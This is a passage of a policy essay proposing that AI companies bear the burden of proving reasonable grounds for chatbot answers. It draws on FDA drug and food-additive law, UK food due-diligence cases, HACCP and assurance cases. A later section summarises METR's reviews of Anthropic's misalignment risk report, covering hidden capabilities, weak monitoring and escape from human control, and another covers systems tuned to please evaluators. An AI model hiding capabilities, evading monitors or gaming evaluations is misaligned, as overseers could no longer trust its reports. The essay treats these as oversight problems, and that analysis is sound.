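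The main difference from a reverse onus is that the drug company can talk to the FDA before it starts. The agency can object to the plan at the fourth step, when it is still easy to change. An AI company preparing for a possible lawsuit has nobody to ask, and may find out years later that a court considers its tests inadequate.

### Food ingredients in the United States

American law has two routes for a new food ingredient, which differ mainly in who decides whether the evidence is good enough. Since 1958, a company that wants to use a new food additive has had to show the FDA a "reasonable certainty" that the additive is not harmful under its intended conditions of use. Unlike a drug's benefits, an additive's usefulness cannot justify a risk to health.

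The company usually starts with animal studies and an estimate of how much people will eat. By default, the FDA allows people no more than a hundredth of the largest dose that did not harm the animals. If that dose was 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams a day for someone weighing 60 kilograms. The margin allows for differences between animals and people, and among people. An AI company could also leave a margin between its test results and what it assumes about real use, though nobody has established how large it should be.

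The second route avoids FDA approval. A substance is not legally an additive if it is generally recognised as safe (GRAS) by qualified experts for its intended use. This exemption makes sense for vinegar or salt, but a company can also decide for itself that a new substance is GRAS and sell it without telling the FDA. The law requires evidence as good as an additive would need, and experts must generally accept that evidence. But if the company doesn't disclose its decision, outsiders can't check whether it has met that standard.

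Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined the 451 GRAS decisions that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. In every case, the people who judged the substance's safety worked for the company, worked for a consultancy it had chosen, or sat on a panel selected by the company or the consultancy. A company can keep looking until it finds experts who agree with it, though those experts may still be right. The decisions that companies did not send to the FDA may well have been weaker.

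In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from the American company Daily Harvest. The company identified the likely cause as tara flour, an unusual ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA concluded that tara flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) only after people had eaten it.

Defenders of self-determination reply that the company remains liable if the substance is unsafe, and that a full review of every low-risk ingredient would overwhelm the FDA. The agency took a similar view for many years. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026) calls a new proposal to require notices a reversal of that position.

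The reform began in March 2025, when the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore abolishing self-determination. On 11 August 2026, the agency proposed a milder rule, under which companies could still make the decision themselves but would have to notify the FDA (NutraIngredients, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FDA's reasons included inadequate analyses behind companies' decisions and products that stayed on sale after it had stopped evaluating the company's notice.

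The proposal still wouldn't require approval before sale. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026), a company could sell the substance while the FDA reviewed its notice. For substances already on the market, the company could at first file a short notice without the safety data. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for comments. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* (2026), companies will have about 20 months from the rule's publication to comply if the FDA adopts it unchanged. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) predicts disputes about whether the FDA has the legal power to demand notices and the capacity to handle them.

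Under a reverse onus for AI, as under self-determination, the company would decide alone whether its evidence was adequate, and nobody would look at that evidence until a customer sued. But the company would then have to prove its case. Requiring it to file a short summary of its tests before release would make it harder to invent evidence later, and would cost much less than an approval system.

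### The British due diligence defence

Under the UK's Food Safety Act 1990, a business can commit an offence without intending to, for example by selling food that is not of the quality the customer demanded. Section 21 gives the business a defence if it proves that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. The precautions are the system the business sets up, and diligence means making sure the system operates. If a restaurant has an excellent cleaning schedule but nobody follows it, the restaurant has taken precautions but has not exercised due diligence.

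An older case, *Smedleys v Breed* (1974), shows why such a defence matters. A customer had found a caterpillar in a tin of peas. Smedleys had produced about 3.5 million tins that season and received four complaints of foreign matter. The magistrates accepted that the company had taken all reasonable care. The House of Lords still upheld the conviction, because the law then excused only unavoidable contamination, and someone could have spotted that caterpillar. Under the 1990 Act, Smedleys would have had a good chance of acquittal.

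In *Bibby-Cheshire v Golden Wonder* (1972), a case about an underweight bag of crisps, the court accepted a defence that allowed for occasional errors. The manufacturer used the best packing machines available, which still produced some light bags, and regularly checked the weights. An AI company with a very low error rate is in a similar position. Almost any single false answer looks avoidable afterwards, so holding the company liable whenever it could have prevented a false answer would amount to strict liability.

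Courts have been less willing to excuse sellers who relied entirely on someone else's promise. In *Garrett v Boots Chemists* (1980), Boots sold pencils whose paint contained too much lead. It had told its suppliers about the legal limit and made compliance a condition of its orders, but had not tested any pencils. The court held that a large retailer should have taken random samples, though it said a village shop might not need to. In *Rotherham v Raysun* (1988), an importer had tested one packet of crayons from a consignment of more than 100,000, and the court found this inadequate too.

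A food business can rely on an outside check that it has good reason to trust. In *Carrick v Taunton Vale Meat Traders* (1994), a company charged with selling unfit meat succeeded in its defence because an official inspector had passed the meat. The inspector was independent and had examined the actual meat, whereas a developer's general accuracy score is not independent and does not check the particular claim in question.

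Section 21 also contains rules for shops that neither prepared nor imported the food. A shop that sold the food under another company's brand has a defence if someone else was at fault and the shop could not reasonably have been expected to know of the problem. A shop that sold it under its own brand must also show that it made reasonable checks or reasonably relied on the supplier's. This distinction fits chatbots well. An airline that puts its name on a chatbot invites customers to trust the airline, so it should have to check the answers. A small hotel that links to another company's clearly labelled travel assistant should have less to prove.

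A company can sometimes blame an employee. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf. Tesco avoided conviction under similar wording in another Act because its head office had set up a proper system and the shop's manager had failed to follow it. An airline might use the same argument if an employee loaded the wrong fare file, but it could not blame its chatbot, because a chatbot is not "another person" in law.

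### Hazard analysis

The records behind a due diligence defence often come from a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The American food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make safe food for astronauts. Testing the finished food was not enough. If 1 per cent of packs are contaminated, a laboratory that tests 60 has a 55 per cent chance of finding none of the contaminated ones (0.99⁶⁰), and testing destroys each pack. Pillsbury therefore concentrated on the steps in production where it could prevent or remove a hazard.

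Most British food businesses must now use procedures based on HACCP. The table shows how the method works for cooked chicken and how an airline could adapt it.

| Step | Cooked chicken | Refund answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Salmonella survives cooking | The chatbot gives a deadline that has changed |
| Choose a control point | The oven | The search for the current fare rule |
| Set a limit | 70°C at the centre for two minutes | Every answer about a deadline must match a rule in force that day |
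| Monitor it | Staff use a probe thermometer | Software compares the date in each answer with the rule |
| Correct failures | Cook for longer or throw away | Block the answer and pass the passenger to staff |
| Verify the system | Check the thermometer in boiling water | Staff check a sample of the answers that passed |
| Keep records | Temperatures, times and repairs | Answers, rule versions, blocks and corrections |

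Unlike an accuracy test, this approach can stop a particular false answer before the passenger reads it. The records also concern the disputed answer itself.

The kitchen's limit rests on laboratory research into how quickly heat kills bacteria. The airline has no such research, so it would have to show that its control works, for example by planting wrong deadlines and counting how many get through. A control on deadlines also would not catch an error nobody anticipated, such as a chatbot quoting the right deadline for the wrong type of ticket.

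HACCP records can also be false. In 2005, meat from the butcher John Tudor & Son caused an E. coli outbreak in South Wales that made more than 150 people ill, mostly schoolchildren, and killed a five-year-old boy, Mason Jones. The business had a HACCP plan and inspectors had visited it, but it used one vacuum-packing machine for both raw and cooked meat. The public inquiry under Hugh Pennington found that William Tudor, who ran the business, had misled inspectors and falsified records. A court should therefore give more weight to an automatic software log that the company cannot easily edit than to a form somebody fills in at the end of the day.

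### The laws compared

| | Who proves what | When | Main evidence | Who checks | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug (US) | The maker proves that it works and is safe enough for its stated use | Before sale | Controlled trials | FDA | Major changes need approval first |
| Food additive (US) | The maker proves a reasonable certainty of no harm | Before sale | Safety studies and estimates of intake | FDA | A new use needs new permission |
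| Self-determined GRAS (US) | The maker satisfies itself that experts recognise the substance as safe | Before sale | Generally accepted safety evidence | The maker's chosen experts | The maker decides again |
| Food offence (UK) | The prosecutor proves the offence, then the seller proves due diligence | After a charge | Control records, samples and supplier checks | Inspectors and the court | The business reviews its procedures |
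| Reverse onus for AI | The company proves reasonable grounds for the model's claim | After a dispute, from evidence it held when the system answered | Tests, monitoring and logs | The court | The evidence must cover the new version |

The last row combines the timing of British food law with some of the evidence that drug law requires. This seems right for most chatbots, since the risk of a wrong answer about a fare does not justify years of trials. The case for requiring someone outside the company to approve the evidence first is much stronger for answers about drug doses.

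### Where AI systems differ

Two tablets from the same batch are nearly identical, but a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. A drug company can also study one formula for years and then sell it for decades. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, so by the time a study of that length ended, nobody would still be using the model it tested.

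The FDA's draft on AI suggests a partial solution. A drug manufacturer can propose a plan in advance for changing the AI models it uses to make a drug, and the agency can tell it which changes it may make without asking first. A deployer could likewise decide that new wording in the chatbot's greeting needs only 50 test questions, but a new model needs the whole test. It should decide this before it knows how the new version performs.

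Drug trials usually measure something definite, such as how many patients are alive after a year. A model's answer about a fare is just as easy to judge. But many answers, such as advice on whether to refinance a mortgage, have no agreed standard to check them against, and evaluators are often tempted to measure something easier. Doctors in the 1980s gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. When a large American trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo. A benchmark score can mislead in the same way if it measures recall of published facts but the company uses it to defend the model's advice.

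The third difference is that a drug has a short list of approved uses, while people can ask a general assistant about anything. For prescription drugs, a doctor also stands between the company and the patient, but people use an assistant without an expert in between. The developer can't run a controlled study for every kind of question, but it can state where it has good evidence and have the assistant express more doubt elsewhere. If it advertises the assistant as useful for everything, a court can fairly ask for evidence covering all those uses.

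### Protection, cost and delay

The strongest evidence that drug law protects people is the number of unsupported claims that the expert panels found after 1962. But requiring sellers to prove their claims is expensive and slow. Prasad and Makary estimate that one major trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and write that the average time to bring a new drug to market easily exceeds seven years. Patients who could have benefited may die in the meantime, and they are harder to identify afterwards than the victims of a bad drug.

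The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in 1973. The number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments. He concluded that consumers had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that there were declines in other countries too, so the law probably caused only part of it.

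The evidence on HACCP is also mixed. After the United States required it in meat and poultry plants in the late 1990s, the share of chickens that tested positive for salmonella roughly halved within a few years. But the rate of human salmonella infections changed little over the next two decades. People also catch salmonella from other foods and from animals, so the plants may have controlled salmonella in their own products without much effect on total infections.

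For AI, the harm from delay depends on how bad the existing system is. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week and 2 per cent are wrong. A new version should reduce this to 1 per cent, but it has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that raises the rate to 15 per cent. Without a test, the airline would take four weeks to notice the fault. Assume that a test of either length would always find the fault, and that the airline would then keep the old version.

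| What the airline does | Expected wrong answers in four weeks |
|---|---|
| Releases the new version at once | 960 |
| Tests for one week first | 530 |
| Tests for four weeks first | 800 |

One week of testing prevents most of the harm from a faulty version. Testing for three more weeks leaves passengers with the worse chatbot for no benefit. A longer test might be worth it if it found faults that a short one missed, or if a wrong answer could kill someone.

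Small businesses also need a cheaper way to comply. Britain's Food Standards Agency gives cafés and small shops a free pack called *Safer food, better business*, which contains safety procedures and a diary. Staff sign the diary each day and write details only when something goes wrong. A regulator could produce a similar pack for hotels and shops that buy a chatbot. It could include standard test questions about prices, opening hours and refunds, so that owners would have to supply the right answers but not design the test themselves.

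## Assembling the evidence and having it checked

A company may have tested its chatbot, kept its logs and read the complaints about it, but a court needs to know how that evidence supports one particular answer the chatbot gave. Engineers have a format for showing this, called an assurance case, or a safety case when the subject is safety. Britain began requiring a safety case for every offshore oil installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

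An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "this platform is safe enough to operate". It then lists sub-claims that would together establish the top claim, with the evidence for each. A good case also lists the known doubts about the evidence, with the company's answer to each or an admission that it has none.

### A case for one answer

For a disputed answer, the top claim is "when the system gave this answer, we had reasonable grounds to trust it".

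| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| We know which system answered, and from what source | Conversation log, version record | The log may name the product but not the model |
| Answers of this kind are rarely wrong | Accuracy test, sample of live answers | The test questions may differ from the user's |
| The system was no more confident than its record justified | Calibration results | The scores may be unreliable on this subject |
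| Nothing pushed the system towards a falsehood | Honesty test with the real instructions | The model may have noticed the test |
| A capable search left no serious fault unfixed | Red-team log, planted faults, retests | The testers may have shared a blind spot |
| Nothing we had learned since then undermined the rest | Monitoring, complaints | Nobody may have read the complaints |
| A responsible person relied on this evidence | Dated approval | She may have seen only a summary |

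Suppose a court is 90 per cent sure of each of the seven sub-claims. If they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, so the company has proved every point but not its whole case. Philosophers of law call this the conjunction problem, and courts usually avoid it by deciding each point separately. Without assuming independence,

chance that all are true ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts).

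If the company has a 1 per cent doubt about each of the seven sub-claims, it can be at least 93 per cent sure that all of them are true. A 40 per cent doubt about any one of them limits it to 60 per cent, however good the other evidence is, so it should work on the weakest sub-claim first. Not every case needs all seven. An airline whose model almost always answers fare questions correctly can manage without calibration results, but it still needs to know which version gave the answer.

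A neat assurance case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed the plane was safe after decades of flying. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open when it handed over the work, and an independent adviser had approved it without checking it properly.

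### An airline's refund chatbot

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. On 1 September, an airline launches a chatbot that answers refund questions using the airline's policy pages. On 14 October, it gives two passengers a wrong deadline. Nadia has an ordinary ticket, and the chatbot tells her she has 60 days to claim, although the page it opened gives 30. Tom's ticket combines flights on this airline and a partner. The chatbot tells him he has 30 days, but the partner's limit of 14 days applies. Both claim too late.

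The airline held these records on 14 October, all for the version that answered:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy pages | Staff checked them against the fare rules on 1 October |
| Accuracy test, August | 1 wrong in 540 on ordinary tickets, 2 wrong in 60 on shared tickets |
| Honesty test | 200 questions with and without the sales instructions, and no true answer became false |
| Red-teaming | Testers found 18 of 20 planted errors and seven real faults. Staff fixed six, but not the one on shared tickets |
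| Live sample, September | 0 wrong in 360 on ordinary tickets, 2 wrong in 40 on shared tickets |
| Complaints | Five about shared tickets, all unread |
| Approval | The head of customer service cited the August test |

If the August and September results are comparable and the questions are independent, the chatbot got one of 900 answers wrong on ordinary tickets, and the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 0.5 per cent. On shared tickets it got four of 100 wrong, with an upper bound of about 9 per cent. The airline has no calibration results. This matters little for Nadia but more for Tom, because a confidence score might have picked out answers like his.

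| Legal test | Nadia's answer | Tom's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Met | Met |
| Reliance | Met | Doubtful, if the approval considered only the overall rate |
| Fit | Met | Weak, with only 100 similar questions |
| Stakes | Probably met for the price of a ticket | Probably not met |
| Own files | Met | Not met, because of the open fault and the complaints |

The airline should win against Nadia and lose to Tom. That is hard on Nadia, because the answer she got was just as wrong, but a rule requiring reasonable grounds does not make the airline guarantee every answer. Her best argument is that simple software could have compared the date in the answer with the date on the page. If such a check was cheap and widely used, a careful company might not have trusted the chatbot without it.

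For ordinary tickets, the cheapest improvement is to have software copy the relevant clause word for word above the chatbot's summary. Nadia would then have seen "30 days". This would not reliably help Tom, because the software could quote the wrong rule. For shared tickets, the chatbot should pass questions to staff rather than answer them until the airline has loaded and tested its partner's rules. If it gets 2,000 such questions a month and each takes four minutes, staff would spend about 133 hours on them. At $30 an hour, the airline would spend $4,000 to avoid about 80 wrong answers, or $50 each, which is less than many refunds.

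### An assistant asked about a private person

In the other example, a user asks a general assistant whether a named vet in a small town has ever been in trouble with her regulator. With web search off, the assistant replies from memory that the regulator suspended her in 2019 for falsifying vaccination records. The regulator never suspended her. The user repeats the accusation online, the vet loses clients, and she sues the developer, which also operates the assistant.

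| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on general questions | 92% right |
| Accuracy on little-known living people | Of 250 answers given, 175 right and 75 wrong |
| Invented misconduct | 12 cases in 1,000 answers about professionals with clean records |
| Calibration | On such people, answers scored at 60–70% confidence were right 45% of the time |
| Honesty test | For 70 of 100 such people, the neutral answers contradicted each other |
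| Red-teaming | The log rates invented misconduct as severe, with a fix planned for the next version |
| Live sample | Three conversations out of 2,000 concerned little-known people |
| Source of the answer | None recorded |

The court has to decide whether to trust an answer that contains an accusation. That depends on what share of the assistant's accusations are true, which can be low even though, as the developer might point out, 98.8 per cent of its answers about innocent professionals contained no accusation. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions about professionals a year, 1 per cent of the people concerned have a disciplinary record, and the assistant correctly recalls 40 per cent of those records. It then makes 400 true accusations and about 1,190 false ones, so three quarters of its accusations are false.

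The developer has plenty of evidence that predates the answer, and somebody may have relied on it, but most of it counts against trusting the answer. The 92 per cent figure fails the fit test. The developer fails the stakes and own-files tests because its log shows that staff knew of a severe fault and left it in place. The live sample and the honesty results add almost nothing either way. If the *Hepps* rule left the burden of proving fault on the vet, as it might in the United States, the log would be her best evidence.

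Showing a confidence score would be easy but would not solve the problem, because saying that the vet was probably suspended still damages her, and the score behind that statement is too high. Quoting a source would work much better, because the assistant could search the regulator's public register and repeat only what it finds there. The easiest safe change is for the assistant to decline to describe misconduct by private people from memory and direct the user to the register. Users would lose 400 true answers a year but could still find most of them in a minute. For a harmless question, such as where the vet trained, a tentative answer with an accurate confidence score would be enough.

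### Relying on the developer's evidence

The airline in the example probably did not train its model and has no means of inspecting it. To rely on the developer's evidence, it would need at least:

- the exact model version and settings, and any safeguard that can pass questions to another model;
- accuracy results by subject, with separate figures for answers from memory and from documents;
- the test methods and the unfavourable results;
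- calibration results, with the wording used to ask for confidence;
- honesty results for each kind of pressure;
- the faults from red-teaming and live use that remain open;
- permission to show all this to a court.

Developers will object to handing over some of this evidence, since a list of unfixed faults could help attackers or competitors. An independent evaluator could read the full records and check whether the developer's summary is fair.

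The airline must then test whatever it added. For a correct answer from its policy pages, the page has to be current, the software has to find the right page, and the model has to report it accurately. If these three steps fail at rates a, b and c, then

chance of a wrong answer ≤ a + b + c.

Suppose the rates are 0.5, 2 and 1 per cent, which add up to at most 3.5 per cent. The developer can measure only the last rate, and it did so on documents that may be simpler than fare rules. The airline should therefore also put 400 real questions to the finished chatbot and expect no more than about 14 errors. If it finds 30, at least one of the three figures is wrong for its chatbot. A contractual promise that the model is accurate can't replace this test, as Boots found when it relied on its suppliers' promises about their pencils.

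An update to the model can immediately make the earlier evidence unreliable. Suppose the airline asks the old and new versions the same 600 questions, and the old one gets three wrong and the new one four. If only one question is wrong in both, the update has fixed two errors and introduced three. The airline therefore has to read the errors as well as count them, and repeat the red-team tests on the subjects where a mistake would be expensive.

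Some developers change a model without telling their customers. To catch this, an airline could ask its chatbot the same 50 questions every day. If an update makes the chatbot wrong on 5 per cent of such questions, the chance of at least one error that day is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. If the error rate is only 0.5 per cent, the chance is 22 per cent. A contract should therefore require notice of changes and let the deployer keep the old version while it tests the new one. If the developer breaks that promise, a statute could let the airline rely on its earlier evidence until the airline should have noticed the change, and make the developer prove its grounds instead.

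### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators have begun to check developers' assurance cases, although the best-documented example concerns catastrophic risk rather than everyday wrong answers. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developer intended. This argument resembles an assurance case, with eight numbered claims, sub-claims under several of them and a list of limitations. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.

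METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk in July had been low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

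A method that would produce a low risk estimate whether the risk was low or high provides little evidence, as does a weak red-team search that finds nothing. If a conclusion that risk is low depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, it will stop holding as the models improve. A company's conclusion that its chatbot is trustworthy could have the same weakness if the chatbot has rarely misled anyone because it has so far handled only easy questions.

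METR had drawn a similar distinction in the spring. It agreed with Anthropic's earlier conclusion about the risk of AI systems automating AI research, but would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report (METR, 2026). This difference could decide a case under a reverse onus, because the company has to show that its own grounds were good when the system answered, and an expert's agreement based on other evidence doesn't show that.

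Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR later had far more access, including to extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

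Although METR had more access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A court should ask for a similar table from any evaluator whose report a company relies on.

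In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) separately assessed whether it had enough information, whether the analysis was rigorous and where it disagreed. Someone checking the airline's file could do the same, and might find that the airline had shown her everything and calculated its error rates correctly, but disagree with its decision to leave open the fault on shared tickets.

### Outside auditors

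In September 2026 six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments it lists also don't require anyone to measure how often a model misinforms its users, so an airline could not defend a model's answer about a refund by showing that the model's developer had hired one of these auditors.

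People also disagree about who is independent enough to check the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's, and said that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. METR's published criticisms suggest that the ties have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement after a bad review.

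Auditors also need something to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could verify. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risk but a much smaller one for refunds, where an auditor can compare each answer with the fare rules.

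The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's procedures, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify them. A certificate shows that the company has a process for testing its chatbot, but not that the chatbot passed. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" for audits of leading developers. The lowest relies heavily on what the company provides, and the highest is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Levels like these would help a court decide how much weight to give an audit.

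Legislation could give auditors firmer powers, but its terms are still in dispute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the Frontier Act, which is already before Congress, and says the draft is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. That would make it easier to find an evaluator, but also easier for a company to find a lenient one, as food companies can when they choose their own safety experts.

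### Optimising for the evaluator

Evaluators can compare a statement only with what they believe to be true, so critics of truthfulness standards argue that companies will build systems that seem credible to evaluators rather than truthful ones.

This can happen without any bad intent. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a chatbot, each on a separate set of 500 questions, and every version is really wrong 2 per cent of the time. There is about an even chance that at least one version will make five errors or fewer, and so appear to be wrong 1 per cent of the time or less. If the company releases that version and puts its score in the file, the error rate it reports will probably be too low, even though it reported the test result honestly.

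Penalties can also encourage a company to make changes that increase harm. A chatbot might make ten absurd errors a week, such as giving a refund deadline of 900 days, and ten plausible ones, such as giving 60 days instead of 30. Suppose every error does the same harm, but evaluators deduct four points for an absurd error and one for a plausible one. A change that halved the absurd errors and doubled the plausible ones would reduce the weekly penalty from 50 points to 40, but increase the number of harmful answers from 20 to 25.

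A system can also mislead without stating anything false. A chatbot that answers a question about bereavement refunds with "most passengers in your position buy a flexible ticket" may leave the customer believing that no refund exists. If the standard penalises only false statements, a company that profits from misleading people has a reason to use more answers like this, and customers who trust the certificate may be less alert to them. A system could also lose points for a correct answer if the evaluators share a mistaken belief about the subject.

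Some of these objections have good answers. A company can remove the advantage of picking the luckiest version by retesting the chosen one on questions it has not seen. Evaluators can base penalties on harm where they can estimate it. They can also catch misleading answers by showing the model's answers to 200 ordinary people and asking what those people now believe about their refund. A reverse onus gives companies less room to please the evaluator than a certificate does, because a dispute starts with a customer who lost money, and the company chose neither her nor her question.

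Shared mistakes are harder to address. A company should be able to argue in court that the evaluators were wrong, and its system can reduce the risk by attributing disputed statements to a source. Neither measure fully solves the problem, which is a good reason to start with subjects where the truth is easy to establish.

### A checklist or a judgment in each case

A statute could set out a fixed checklist and presume that any company that completed it had reasonable grounds. The customer would then have to rebut that presumption. The EU's AI Act already takes this approach with high-risk systems, presuming that they meet its requirements if they follow official European standards covering those requirements.

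A small hotel would benefit most from a list of required evidence set in advance. The list might require the hotel to test the current version of its model on 200 recent guest questions with no serious error, name someone to check the prices and opening hours, sample live answers monthly and keep a log of complaints. The owner would know beforehand what was enough, and an insurer could price the remaining risk. If courts decided case by case, she might learn only at trial that she had needed 400 questions.

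But a list lets companies stop once they have done everything on it. It also goes out of date, and companies that help write it will be tempted to include only what they already do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an American court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The court could not have reached that decision if it had been bound by a checklist written the year before.

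A combination seems best. The presumption could cover narrow subjects with checkable answers and moderate stakes, and last only until the model changes or the checklist expires. A customer could rebut it by pointing to a fault the company knew about or a complaint it ignored. Nadia would have to overcome the presumption, while Tom could rebut it with the airline's own red-team log. There should be no presumption for accusations or drug doses, so the developer in the vet's case would have to defend the answer on its actual evidence.
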